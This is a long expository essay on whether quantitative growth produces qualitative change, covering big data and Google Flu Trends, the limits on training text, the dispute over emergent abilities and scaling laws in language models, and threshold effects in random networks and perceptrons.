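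Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's *Big Data* (2013) made a more careful case, though it too declared that "The quantitative change has led to a qualitative one." The book argues that once researchers have nearly all the cases instead of a sample, they can tolerate errors in individual records and often settle for knowing what happens without knowing why. It compares the change to film, in which still photographs of a horse become a moving picture when shown at 24 a second. The horse seems to move because human vision merges pictures shown in quick enough succession, so this threshold depends partly on the observer, as does the one at which Engels's wire starts to glow.

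Data sets that cover nearly all cases are also rarer than they seem. In *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012), danah boyd and Kate Crawford pointed out that Twitter users are not a representative sample of people, and that accounts are not the same as users. A larger sample does not correct this. If 60% of the public hold an opinion but only 50% of a website's users do, a random survey of 1,000 users will give about 50%, with a margin of error of about three points. Surveying 100 million users shrinks the margin to a hundredth of a point, but the result is still ten points too low. Boyd and Crawford also warned that very large collections contain meaningless patterns, citing a correlation between American share prices and butter production in Bangladesh.

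Floridi argued in a 2012 editorial that the real difficulty was finding the small patterns that matter among the countless ones that don't, which requires knowing what to ask. This is a good answer to the claim that data can be interpreted without theory, but it leaves open whether a machine could learn what to ask.

The Ukrainian scholar Roman Kolodii (2020) denies in *Cogito, ergo sum homo* that data changed the machines. He argues that better machines came first and made it possible to collect more data, so a change in quality caused the change in quantity. He does grant that big data blur the line between quantity and quality, since enough figures about someone's habits, fears and preferences add up to something like a biography. He is largely right about the order, but this doesn't settle the question, because the pictures that better machines helped to collect then allowed neural networks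 to do things they could not do before.

Kolodii also holds that a machine would change in kind only if its intelligence approached a human's, and he uses Searle's Chinese room to argue that more data cannot bring this about. That argument already assumes perfect answers, so ImageNet has no bearing on it.

### Google Flu Trends

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier opened their book with Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's Google searches. Google's engineers had compared 50 million common search terms with official American figures for visits to doctors, and kept the 45 that fitted best. The service started in 2008 and could report a week or two sooner than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with official figures that the engineers had held back for testing.

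Google Flu Trends then missed the first wave of swine flu in the spring of 2009, outside the usual season, and Google revised it. David Lazer and colleagues, in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), found that from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 weeks out of 108. Early in 2013 they were more than double the official figure. Google's average error was 56% larger than that of a simple forecast based on CDC reports that were already two weeks old. However, combining the two sources gave an error 25% smaller than the forecast's alone, so the searches did contain useful information.

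Part of the trouble was that the 50 million search terms were compared with 1,152 official figures that largely repeated one another, because flu rises every winter and one week's figure is close to the last. If the figures had been independent, 1,152 would have been plenty, since the best match among 50 million unrelated random series would have a correlation of only about 0.16. If they were worth only 20 independent readings, the best match would reach about 0.9. The engineers found and removed terms about high-school basketball, which also has a winter season, and could do so because they knew that basketball doesn't cause flu.

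The connection between searches and illness also changed. News reports about flu prompt healthy people to search for it, and Google kept altering its search engine, for instance by suggesting related terms. Translators' records and labelled photographs are more dependable because they contain the answer, whereas a search for "fever" is only an indirect sign that someone is ill. Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015.

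### Limits on human text

Speech researchers used to say that there was no data like more data. Moore, in *There's No Data Like More Data*, asked when enough would be enough. For language models, a more pressing question is whether enough data exists. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that people had published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would use it up sometime between 2026 and 2032. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, some of them machine-generated. If each gain requires ten times as much data, the next step from Qwen3 would take 360 trillion tokens, more than the entire estimated stock.

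Developers can get more out of the text they have. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training on fresh text, but that further repetition helps less and less. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens but set no limit on computing. By averaging several networks and limiting how closely each fitted the text, they matched the results a standard method would get from about five times the data. More computing can therefore replace some data, at least in small models.

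Another option is to let machines produce the data. Banko and Brill tried this in 2001. They trained ten versions of a program on a million words, had them label more text, and kept only the labels on which all ten agreed.

| Training text | "Then" or "than" | "Among" or "between" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words, correct labels | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| With machine labels, 10 million words | 96.2% | 83.4% |
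| With machine labels, 100 million words | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| With machine labels, 500 million words | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 1 billion words, correct labels | 98.8% | 90.2% |

The machine labels improved accuracy slightly at first, then reduced it. When Banko and Brill kept all the labels instead of only the unanimous ones, accuracy at 500 million words fell to 76% on the first pair and to 53% on the second, which is barely better than chance.

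Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar decline in language models in 2024. When each model learned from the previous one's output, rare expressions disappeared first, and the text eventually became nonsense. In those experiments, machine text largely replaced the human text, but other researchers avoided the collapse by keeping the human text and adding machine text to it. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models and found that training on machine-rephrased web text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. But a mixture with one-third rephrased text could reach the same loss five to ten times faster when there was plenty of data.

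Trial and error offers a way round the shortage wherever a computer can check the answer. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton give the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then produced a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a language model, R1-Zero, mainly for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, without showing it worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. It had already learned from almost 15 trillion tokens of text, so trial and error built on human records.

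Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training could make that success more frequent without adding a new ability. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that, given enough attempts, models solved more problems before this kind of training than after it. Researchers at the chip company Nvidia replied that a model trained for longer solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. The answer may depend on how long the training lasts and how varied the problems are.

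METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in 2026, which suggests that a shortage of human text has not yet slowed progress overall. But METR measured well-defined tasks, where a computer can often check the result and trial and error can supply new examples. Nobody has an equally reliable automatic check for a good essay or sound advice, so a shortage of human examples would probably matter more for those tasks.

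## Language models: the dispute over emergent abilities

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that the training loss of language models fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. This seems hard to reconcile with their finding that the largest model, GPT-3, could usually add two three-digit numbers, while a model about a thirteenth of its size rarely could.

### The smooth curve

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token 10% has a loss of 2.3 on it, and a model that was certain of it has a loss of zero. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, averaged this loss over test text for models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. With enough data and the best model size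 for each amount of compute *C*, the average loss *L* followed a scaling law:

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

If compute is in units of 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, *C*₀ is about 310 million.

| Compute (units) | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by 11%. Plotted with logarithms on both axes, the law is a straight line with no jump or bend, and it held over eight powers of ten. GPT-3, which took about 3,600 units, falls between the last two rows. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute, which a decade of growth at the recent pace would provide.

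The line cannot continue for ever, because nobody could predict every word an author will choose. Zhao therefore adds a floor, *L*∞, and applies the power law only to the loss above it:

*L* = *L*∞ + *AC*^(−*α*)

Zhao also treats such laws as local fits whose slopes can differ from one range to another.

A model's average loss can fall smoothly even when its loss on some tokens drops abruptly. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns to add, so its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to zero. Its average loss falls by only 0.00005, which is too little to notice on the loss curve and about as much as it would fall if the developer used 0.05% more compute.

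### GPT-3's arithmetic

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested eight models on ten kinds of arithmetic, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. Each prompt included a few solved examples, and only exact answers counted as correct. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, solved all the two-digit additions, 80% of the three-digit ones, about 25% of the four-digit ones and about 10% of the five-digit ones. The next largest, with 13 billion, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and under 10% of everything else.

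GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. The researchers found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text. Its mistakes, such as failing to carry a one, also suggested that it was calculating.

Other abilities of the same models grew more evenly. When people tried to distinguish short news articles written by a model from those written by journalists, they were right 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% with the largest, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy for the models in between mostly fell between these figures, with no sudden change among the largest models.

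### The definition and the thresholds

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases like GPT-3's arithmetic. In their general definition, emergence is when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior," which is close to Engels's law. They adapted this definition from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and traced it to Philip Anderson's essay. They define an emergent ability more narrowly, as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The table gives some of the model sizes at which they found scores rising.

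| Task or technique | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out the steps of eight-digit additions | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising abusive comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Reasoning step by step through maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
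| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering misleading questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Wei and colleagues call these changes phase transitions, but the model sizes at which they occur range from 40 million parameters to 540 billion. Water's properties change together at one temperature when it boils, but these abilities do not all appear at one model size. Even for the same task, the size depends on the model. LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters for arithmetic that GPT-3 began to manage at 13 billion. Wei and colleagues warn that better data or training could lower these thresholds.

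The thresholds have moved. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that three newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions right, without special training in arithmetic. But one of them, Llama 3 8B, had learned from about 15 trillion tokens, some 50 times as many as GPT-3, and training it took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, over twice GPT-3's total. The threshold has therefore fallen a long way in parameters but not in compute. The number of parameters may have been a misleading control quantity, as atomic weight was for Engels's elements.

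The last row of the table shows the risk of assuming that larger models will fail where a smaller one did. GPT-3 did no better than chance on that test. Its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and suggested one that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, a larger model with the same basic design as GPT-3, later beat chance.

The definition is also problematic because it combines sharpness with unpredictability, and a change can have one without the other. Water freezes sharply but at a predictable temperature. An ability could grow gradually and still surprise everyone who had not measured it.

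### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, of Stanford, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers marked the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is then *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
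|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

When a model is given partial credit, its score might rise from 5 to 9 out of 10 and then slowly approach 10. If only fully correct answers count, the same model appears unable to do the task until, after what looks like minor progress, it usually succeeds. This is another case of the fixed-bar effect, and it links directly to the scaling law because a token's probability is exp(−loss). If a task's answer has *n* tokens with the same loss, the chance of getting them all right is exp(−*n* × loss). A smooth fall in loss on those tokens can therefore produce a steep rise in the whole-answer score, and the rise is steeper for longer answers.

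GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show how much difference this makes. The table below gives the scores that Krakauer and colleagues report for three model sizes. Its last column is the cube root of each score, which is the share of digits a model must get right to reach that score if each answer has three digits and errors are independent.

| Parameters | Sums right | Implied share of digits right |
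|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The share of correct sums rises by 7 points in the first step and 72 in the second, but the first step roughly doubles the model's size while the second multiplies it by 13. Per doubling, the share of correct digits rises by about 20 points in the first step and 13 in the second, so by this measure improvement slows slightly. The calculation is crude, because many of the answers have four digits and a missed carry can spoil the next digit, but the share of correct sums can clearly leap without a sudden jump in the model's underlying ability.

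Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on models from the GPT-3 family, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. They kept the models' answers but changed the scoring to count how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer, and the sudden rise became gradual. They then returned to all-or-nothing scoring with many more questions and found that even the small models scored above chance. A short test can miss such rare successes, because a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

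They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that supplied many of the claimed cases. Only four of its 39 preferred scoring rules had produced a claimed emergent ability. Two rules accounted for more than 92% of the claims: exact match, which accepts only a perfect answer, and a multiple-choice rule that gives a point if the option the model rates most probable is correct and nothing otherwise. Both are common ways to mark a test, so the 92% figure is weaker evidence against the claims than it seems, and would mean more next to the share of all results that used these rules. As a more direct check, they re-marked some of the multiple-choice tests with a rule that takes account of the probability given to each option. The jumps disappeared for Google's LaMDA models.

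Finally, the researchers deliberately produced apparent emergent abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained one set of small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they counted only reconstructions with an error below a cutoff they had chosen, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

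Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful, concluding only that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages. It does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### Thresholds under smoother scoring

One reply is that some tasks are all-or-nothing, such as entering the account number for a bank transfer. Jumps in performance on these tasks therefore matter, even though the model itself may have changed gradually.

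Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection in 2022 but thought it incomplete, because they had also found jumps on tests where the answer is a single choice, not a series of steps that must all be right. Yet when they measured the loss on six of their BIG-Bench tasks, it improved even in small models whose scores were still flat. They acknowledged that this did not explain why the scores began to rise at the model sizes they did.

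*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presented stronger evidence for real thresholds. The team trained more than 30 models, of 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted their scores on 12 tests against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whether they were small with a lot of training or large with less. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

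Those four tests were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, and its Chinese translation. In a leap in the full sense, several separately measured properties should change together at a value nobody chose. Four scores did so here, but two of the tests are Chinese counterparts of the other two, so the results are closer to two independent measurements than four. The scores also climb gradually after the threshold, which shows a change in slope rather than a jump.

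Du and colleagues checked whether the marking was responsible by re-marking the two multiple-choice exams. The average probability that models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the threshold. The other measure they used was the Brier score, the one that had removed the jumps for Schaeffer. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to the options, so lower is better. With four options, a model that knows nothing and gives each of them 25% scores

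(0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75.

A model that guesses at random but assigns all its probability to one answer scores 2 when wrong and 0 when right, or 1.5 on average. It can halve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly across the answers, without getting better at choosing the right one. In Du's models the score fell smoothly at first, but it did not get better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. A smooth measure can therefore give a false impression of progress, although a harsh one can also hide real progress. The same check was not done for the maths problems, which are the ones with several steps.

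The exam threshold may also arise because MMLU requires a model to answer with the letter of an option. A model that has not learned this format will score badly, however many of the tested facts it has learned.

Loss is a better control quantity than size, but only within limits. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) confirms that models with equal loss have similar abilities, even with different architectures, as long as the mix of training data stays the same. Models trained on different text can have the same loss but different abilities. The figure of 2.2 also depends on Du's corpus and how Du divided text into tokens, so it does not apply to another company's model.

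Most tests also don't fit either side's account neatly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores on the other 28 were too noisy to show a pattern, had no trend, got worse, reversed direction or rose suddenly. Some of this irregularity comes from how the experiments were designed. One test of common sense gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another that used more answer choices. An irregular curve is therefore not necessarily evidence of an emergent ability.

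### One model at each size

Developers usually train only one model of each size, because large ones cost so much, so they can miss differences between models of the same size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its examples. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers of 40. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between.

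Suppose that a successful model scores 95% and a failed one 5%, and that the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score then rises steadily, from 23% to 41%, 59% and 77%. A developer who trains one model of each size might well get 5%, 5%, 95% and 95%, and report a breakthrough at the third size. Another developer repeating this with different random seeds could find the breakthrough at the second.

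The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact marking with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so the scoring method does not explain them. Two groups also appeared in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The team reset its last layer 80 times and retrained each copy on news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into a group that scored almost nothing and one that scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All the copies of a version three times as large scored about 25% or better. In this experiment at least, the successful copies had first learned how to answer a multiple-choice question.

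Zhao and colleagues found an abrupt size threshold for learning addition. No model below it learned the general method, and a few just above it did. Most models succeeded only at a larger size, so a developer who trained one model of each size would probably misplace the threshold, much as someone who watched a single supercooled droplet would misplace the freezing point.

### A simpler internal description

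Both sides of the scoring dispute look for emergence in a curve of test scores, but Krakauer and colleagues object that no such curve could settle the matter. A program can go from useless to useful in one step when its programmer adds the last loop, and nobody would call that emergence. They call something emergent only if it allows a shorter description, so they want evidence that the system has reorganised internally.

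They also question the comparison with freezing water. Temperature is a single number, while the "scale" of a language model covers a vast quantity of human writing and billions of parameters, each adjusted by training. In a crystal, simple parts following simple rules produce a complicated result, which they call "knowledge-out". They call a language model "knowledge-in" because much of the complexity was already in the text. Emergence is still possible in such systems, as it is in flocks of birds and in brains, but researchers have to show that the model has found a compact way to represent what it learned, rather than merely absorbing it piece by piece.

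Their best candidate for emergence is a small network trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody showed it a board, but researchers found a representation of one in its internal activity. This evidence is uncertain, because a later study described the same network as using many separate rules of thumb. The experiment also didn't involve making the network larger, so it could at most show emergence without a transition from quantity to quality.

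*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), adopts the same standard and reports that most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue remain untested against it. Addition is among the more promising candidates. *Modular Arithmetic* found that models handle different digit positions, such as the tens and the hundreds, through separate internal pathways. Even models that read a number like 147 as a single token did this, so they had developed the division into digits themselves. Describing addition by digits is far shorter than describing it by eight billion parameters. To connect this account with the jump in GPT-3's scores, researchers would need to compare models of one family on either side of the jump and show that only the larger ones have the pathways.

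Similar evidence for a new mechanism comes from within single training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) copied certain learned attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a network draws on, from a later stage of training into an earlier one. The ability then appeared sooner than it would have otherwise.

Krakauer and colleagues also separate capability from intelligence. A calculator has many capabilities, but they don't help it to acquire others. A mathematician calculates poorly but does "more with less", explaining a great deal with a few ideas. They see language models as doing "more with more", which makes them closer to a huge assembly of calculators. This is a reasonable use of the word "intelligence", but it makes intelligence depend on how economically problems are solved. A machine that could solve every problem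 a mathematician can, but used a thousand times as much energy, would count as less intelligent than the mathematician. Someone worried about what the machine might do would have little reason to be reassured by that.

### Forecasting abilities before they appear

If an ability is unpredictable only because small models score zero, a more sensitive test should make it predictable. The PassUntil method samples answers from a small model until one is right, so it can measure success rates far below 1%. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) instead examines how small models handle the text of an expert's solution, which can reveal progress before a model solves anything itself.

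The most successful results so far come from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They make a test easier by giving the model part of a worked solution, with the final answer removed. One version shows the beginning of the solution and another hides a random share of its words. Accuracy turns out to rise smoothly with the amount of help, and more help has much the same effect as a larger model. The invented figures below show why this is useful. They follow an S-shaped curve,

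accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 2 log₁₀*C* + 5*H* − 46,

*C* is training compute and *H* is the share of the solution revealed.

| Training compute | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.03% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 3% | 27% |
| 10²¹ | 2% | 18% | 73% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 92% | 99% |

A researcher who tests only the first three models, without hints, gets scores close to zero and has almost nothing to extrapolate from. In the last column, the same models' scores clearly show how much each tenfold increase in compute improves performance. The researcher can fit one formula to all nine scores and use it to predict the 50% in the bottom row.

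In the real experiments, van Adrichem and colleagues used a series of models whose scores on the GSM8K maths problems stayed near zero until training reached about 10²² operations. They estimated the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations using only models trained with 10²⁰ or fewer, and came within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law was off by 13 points, and still by 12 when it included models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across several model families and harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines, hints reduced the typical estimation error from 21 points to 4.3.

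These results weaken the claim that such abilities cannot be predicted from smaller models. They also expose an oddity in the 2022 definition, under which a better forecasting method could make an ability stop being emergent without any change to the model.

The method has limits. Its predictions were for models that already existed, and the GSM8K forecast relied on a stronger model that could see the solutions. It also requires a test with known answers, so a developer can use it to estimate when models will solve a particular kind of problem, but not to discover an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

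Other forecasts concern when an ability will appear during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds and tracked when each formed an internal component that one ability depends on. When this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired the ability, typically with about 15% of training still to go before the ability appeared. But the warning sign has to fit the ability. In an artificial language where the component was useful for something else, it gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not acquire the ability, and Howe had to look for a combination of signs instead.

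### Reasoning models

Scaling laws of this kind describe the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models then go through trial-and-error training and write out long chains of working before they answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made its large gains in mathematics this way, without adding parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar compute in the main stage now perform very differently, because later training brings out latent abilities. It therefore estimates the best results a given amount of compute can lead to, rather than the average.

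A ten-step task illustrates how a modest change in behaviour could have such a large effect. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the whole task correctly about 35% of the time. If it learns to check its work and corrects half of its mistakes, it would get each step right 95% of the time and the whole task about 60% of the time. If it corrects nine in ten, those figures rise to 99% and about 90%. In both cases, its first attempt at each step is no better than before. A test that marks only the final answer would show a leap, but this time the leap would also reflect a new mechanism, because the earlier model did not check its work.

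In their survey, Berti and colleagues describe a related shift, in which rewards for exploring different approaches lead a model to move from carrying out procedures to planning a strategy. A higher score alone cannot show whether this is a new ability or a more reliable use of an old one, the same question that divided researchers over trial-and-error training.

Forecasting methods work on models that have had this later training. Van Adrichem's team applied theirs to several such families, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. But the models within each family had similar training and differed mainly in size. A formula fitted to one family can predict how its larger members will perform, but it has no term for a training method not yet invented. A formula fitted to the models of 2023 could not have predicted what reasoning training would add.

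## Small neural networks: sudden learning under controlled conditions

Researchers usually have to infer a threshold in large language models from a few test scores. Simpler systems provide better evidence. Mathematicians can sometimes derive the threshold from the system's rules, and a small network is simple enough that researchers can train it hundreds of times and examine how its parts work.

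### The threshold in a random network

The random networks that illustrated Ellul's claim about connected organisations have a threshold that follows from a short argument. Suppose that *n* points have an average of *c* links each, placed at random, and that a share *S* of the points belongs to one giant cluster. A point lies outside the cluster only if none of its links leads into it. For each other point, the chance that it is in the cluster and also has a link to this one is *cS*/*n*. The chance that this is true of none of them is (1 − *cS*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*cS*) as *n* grows. It must equal the share of points outside the cluster, 1 − *S*, so

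*S* = 1 − exp(−*cS*).

Zero always solves this equation. When *S* is small, the right-hand side is about *cS* − *c*²*S*²/2. If *c* is 1 or less, this is smaller than *S*, so zero is the only solution. If *c* is greater than 1, there is a second solution, which is close to 2(*c* − 1) when *c* is just above 1. The slope of *S* against *c* therefore changes from 0 to 2 at the threshold, which produces the bend.

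In a finite network the bend is slightly rounded because, as Anderson explained, strictly sharp transitions need infinitely many parts. At *c* = 1, the largest cluster typically holds about a tenth of the points in a network of 1,000, and about a hundredth in a network of a million. Other properties have thresholds at other values of *c*. In 1991 Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor noted that the chance of the whole network being connected also changes sharply, at a value that depends on the network's size. For a million points, that value is about 14 links per point.

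### Huberman and Hogg's prediction

In *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (1987), Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto applied similar mathematics to AI programs. They predicted that large programs would change suddenly from disconnected parts into a coherent whole once the number of connections passed a critical value. A student essay by Luu (2017), *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, explains their models. In the simplest one, which is the same as Turing's chain of ideas, each process in a program triggers *z* others on average, and the activity dies out only if *z* is below 1.

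They applied this to a program that searches a tree of choices for a goal. Each point in the tree has *b* branches, and a rule of thumb rejects most of the wrong ones but lets each through with probability *p*. Every wrong branch that gets through leads on average to *bp* more that also get through. When *bp* is below 1, the wrong branches soon run out, and the work grows in proportion to the depth of the tree. When *bp* is above 1, they multiply, and the work grows exponentially. The table applies the formula to trees with ten branches at each point.

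| Wrong branches let through | Points searched, 10 levels | Points searched, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 140 |
| 9% | 24 | 460 |
| 10% | 30 | 2,300 |
| 11% | 39 | 680,000 |
| 12% | 53 | 1.1 billion |

Letting through 11% instead of 9% makes the small search 1.6 times as long and the large one about 1,500 times as long. Someone who had tested the program only on small problems would have had little warning of this. But the program works the same way on both sides of the threshold, so the change is in the length of the search.

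Huberman and Hogg also modelled networks of linked items in which activity spreads from each item to its neighbours and then fades. In simulations with 100 items, they and their colleagues increased the number of links from 20 to 100. Activity began to spread widely at about one link per item, as in the random networks, but the change was smoothed out because there were so few items. Luu did not find the results too surprising, since physicists already knew that very similar systems had thresholds.

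The prediction about connections has not helped much with neural networks. In a standard layer, every artificial neuron receives input from all those in the layer below. Neurons in GPT-3 have at least 12,000 connections each before training begins, far more than a random network needs to join up, yet an untrained network can do nothing useful. The work on search has held up better. *Phase Transitions*, an overview from the 1990s, describes how search problems change from having too few constraints to having too many. The transition is more abrupt in larger problems, and the hardest cases lie close to it.

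### A network that jumps to perfect answers

Around 1990, physicists used methods developed for disordered magnets to derive a genuine jump in learning. They studied a perceptron with *N* weights (parameters), each either +1 or −1. Its input is a list of *N* values, also +1 or −1. The perceptron multiplies each value by the corresponding weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is positive. One such network, the teacher, answers random questions. A second, the student, has to find weights that reproduce all the teacher's answers.

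According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), the threshold for a very large network is about 1.245 examples per weight. Exponentially many different student networks fit the examples below this threshold, but only an exact copy of the teacher fits them above it.

A rough count shows why the error drops to zero suddenly rather than gradually. A student with a share *f* of its weights wrong disagrees with the teacher on a share *ε* = arccos(1 − 2*f*)/π of new questions, so each example eliminates that student with probability *ε*. There are about exp(*NH*) such students, where *H* = −*f* ln *f* − (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *f*). They should all be eliminated once the number of examples per weight exceeds *H*/(−ln(1 − *ε*)).

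| Share of weights wrong | New questions answered wrongly | Examples per weight that eliminate all such students |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 14% | 1.28 |
| 15% | 25% | 1.45 |
| 30% | 37% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The students most like the teacher disappear early, because there are relatively few of them and even a student with only 1% of its weights wrong gets 6% of the answers wrong. The last students to disappear have about 15% of their weights wrong and miss a quarter of new questions. After that, only the teacher's weights are left, and the error falls from 25% to zero. The count puts the threshold too high, at 1.45, because a few unlucky sets of examples leave enormous numbers of students and inflate the average.

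Mathematicians took much longer to confirm the physicists' figure. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* gave an early rigorous proof, but it guaranteed perfect learning only at 2.08 examples per weight. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved that the physicists' method was correct and put the threshold at about 1.249.

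The jump depends on the weights having only two values. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990) showed that when weights and training error both vary smoothly, the error on new questions eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so doubling the examples halves the error, with no threshold. A student with smooth weights can always get a little closer to the teacher, but one with two-valued weights can get no closer than one wrong weight without matching the teacher exactly. Most neural networks have weights that are close to continuous, so the jump in the two-valued case does not imply that they should jump too.

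Even when there are enough examples to determine the answer, finding it can be impractical. A student with 1,000 weights needs about 1,250 examples in principle, but checking every possible set of weights would mean trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. The best fast algorithm that Barbier and colleagues analyse succeeds only above about 1.49 examples per weight, or about 1,490 examples for this student. Between 1,250 and 1,490 examples, it gets stuck on mediocre sets of weights, much as supercooled water stays liquid at temperatures where ice is more stable.

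### From word position to word meaning

More data can also change the method a network should use. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) analysed a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that determines how much each word draws on the others. The layer can do this by meaning or by position, for instance by always giving most weight to the neighbouring word.

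The artificial sentences have two words, each represented by *d* random numbers. A teacher combines the words partly by position and partly by meaning, and a student layer learns from *n* examples. The student has two good solutions, one based largely on position and the other on meaning. When *n*/*d* is small, the positional solution has the lower training loss, but above a critical value the semantic solution does. The difference between the two losses changes smoothly as *n*/*d* rises, but the better solution switches abruptly. The more the task depends on position, the more data it takes to reach the switch.

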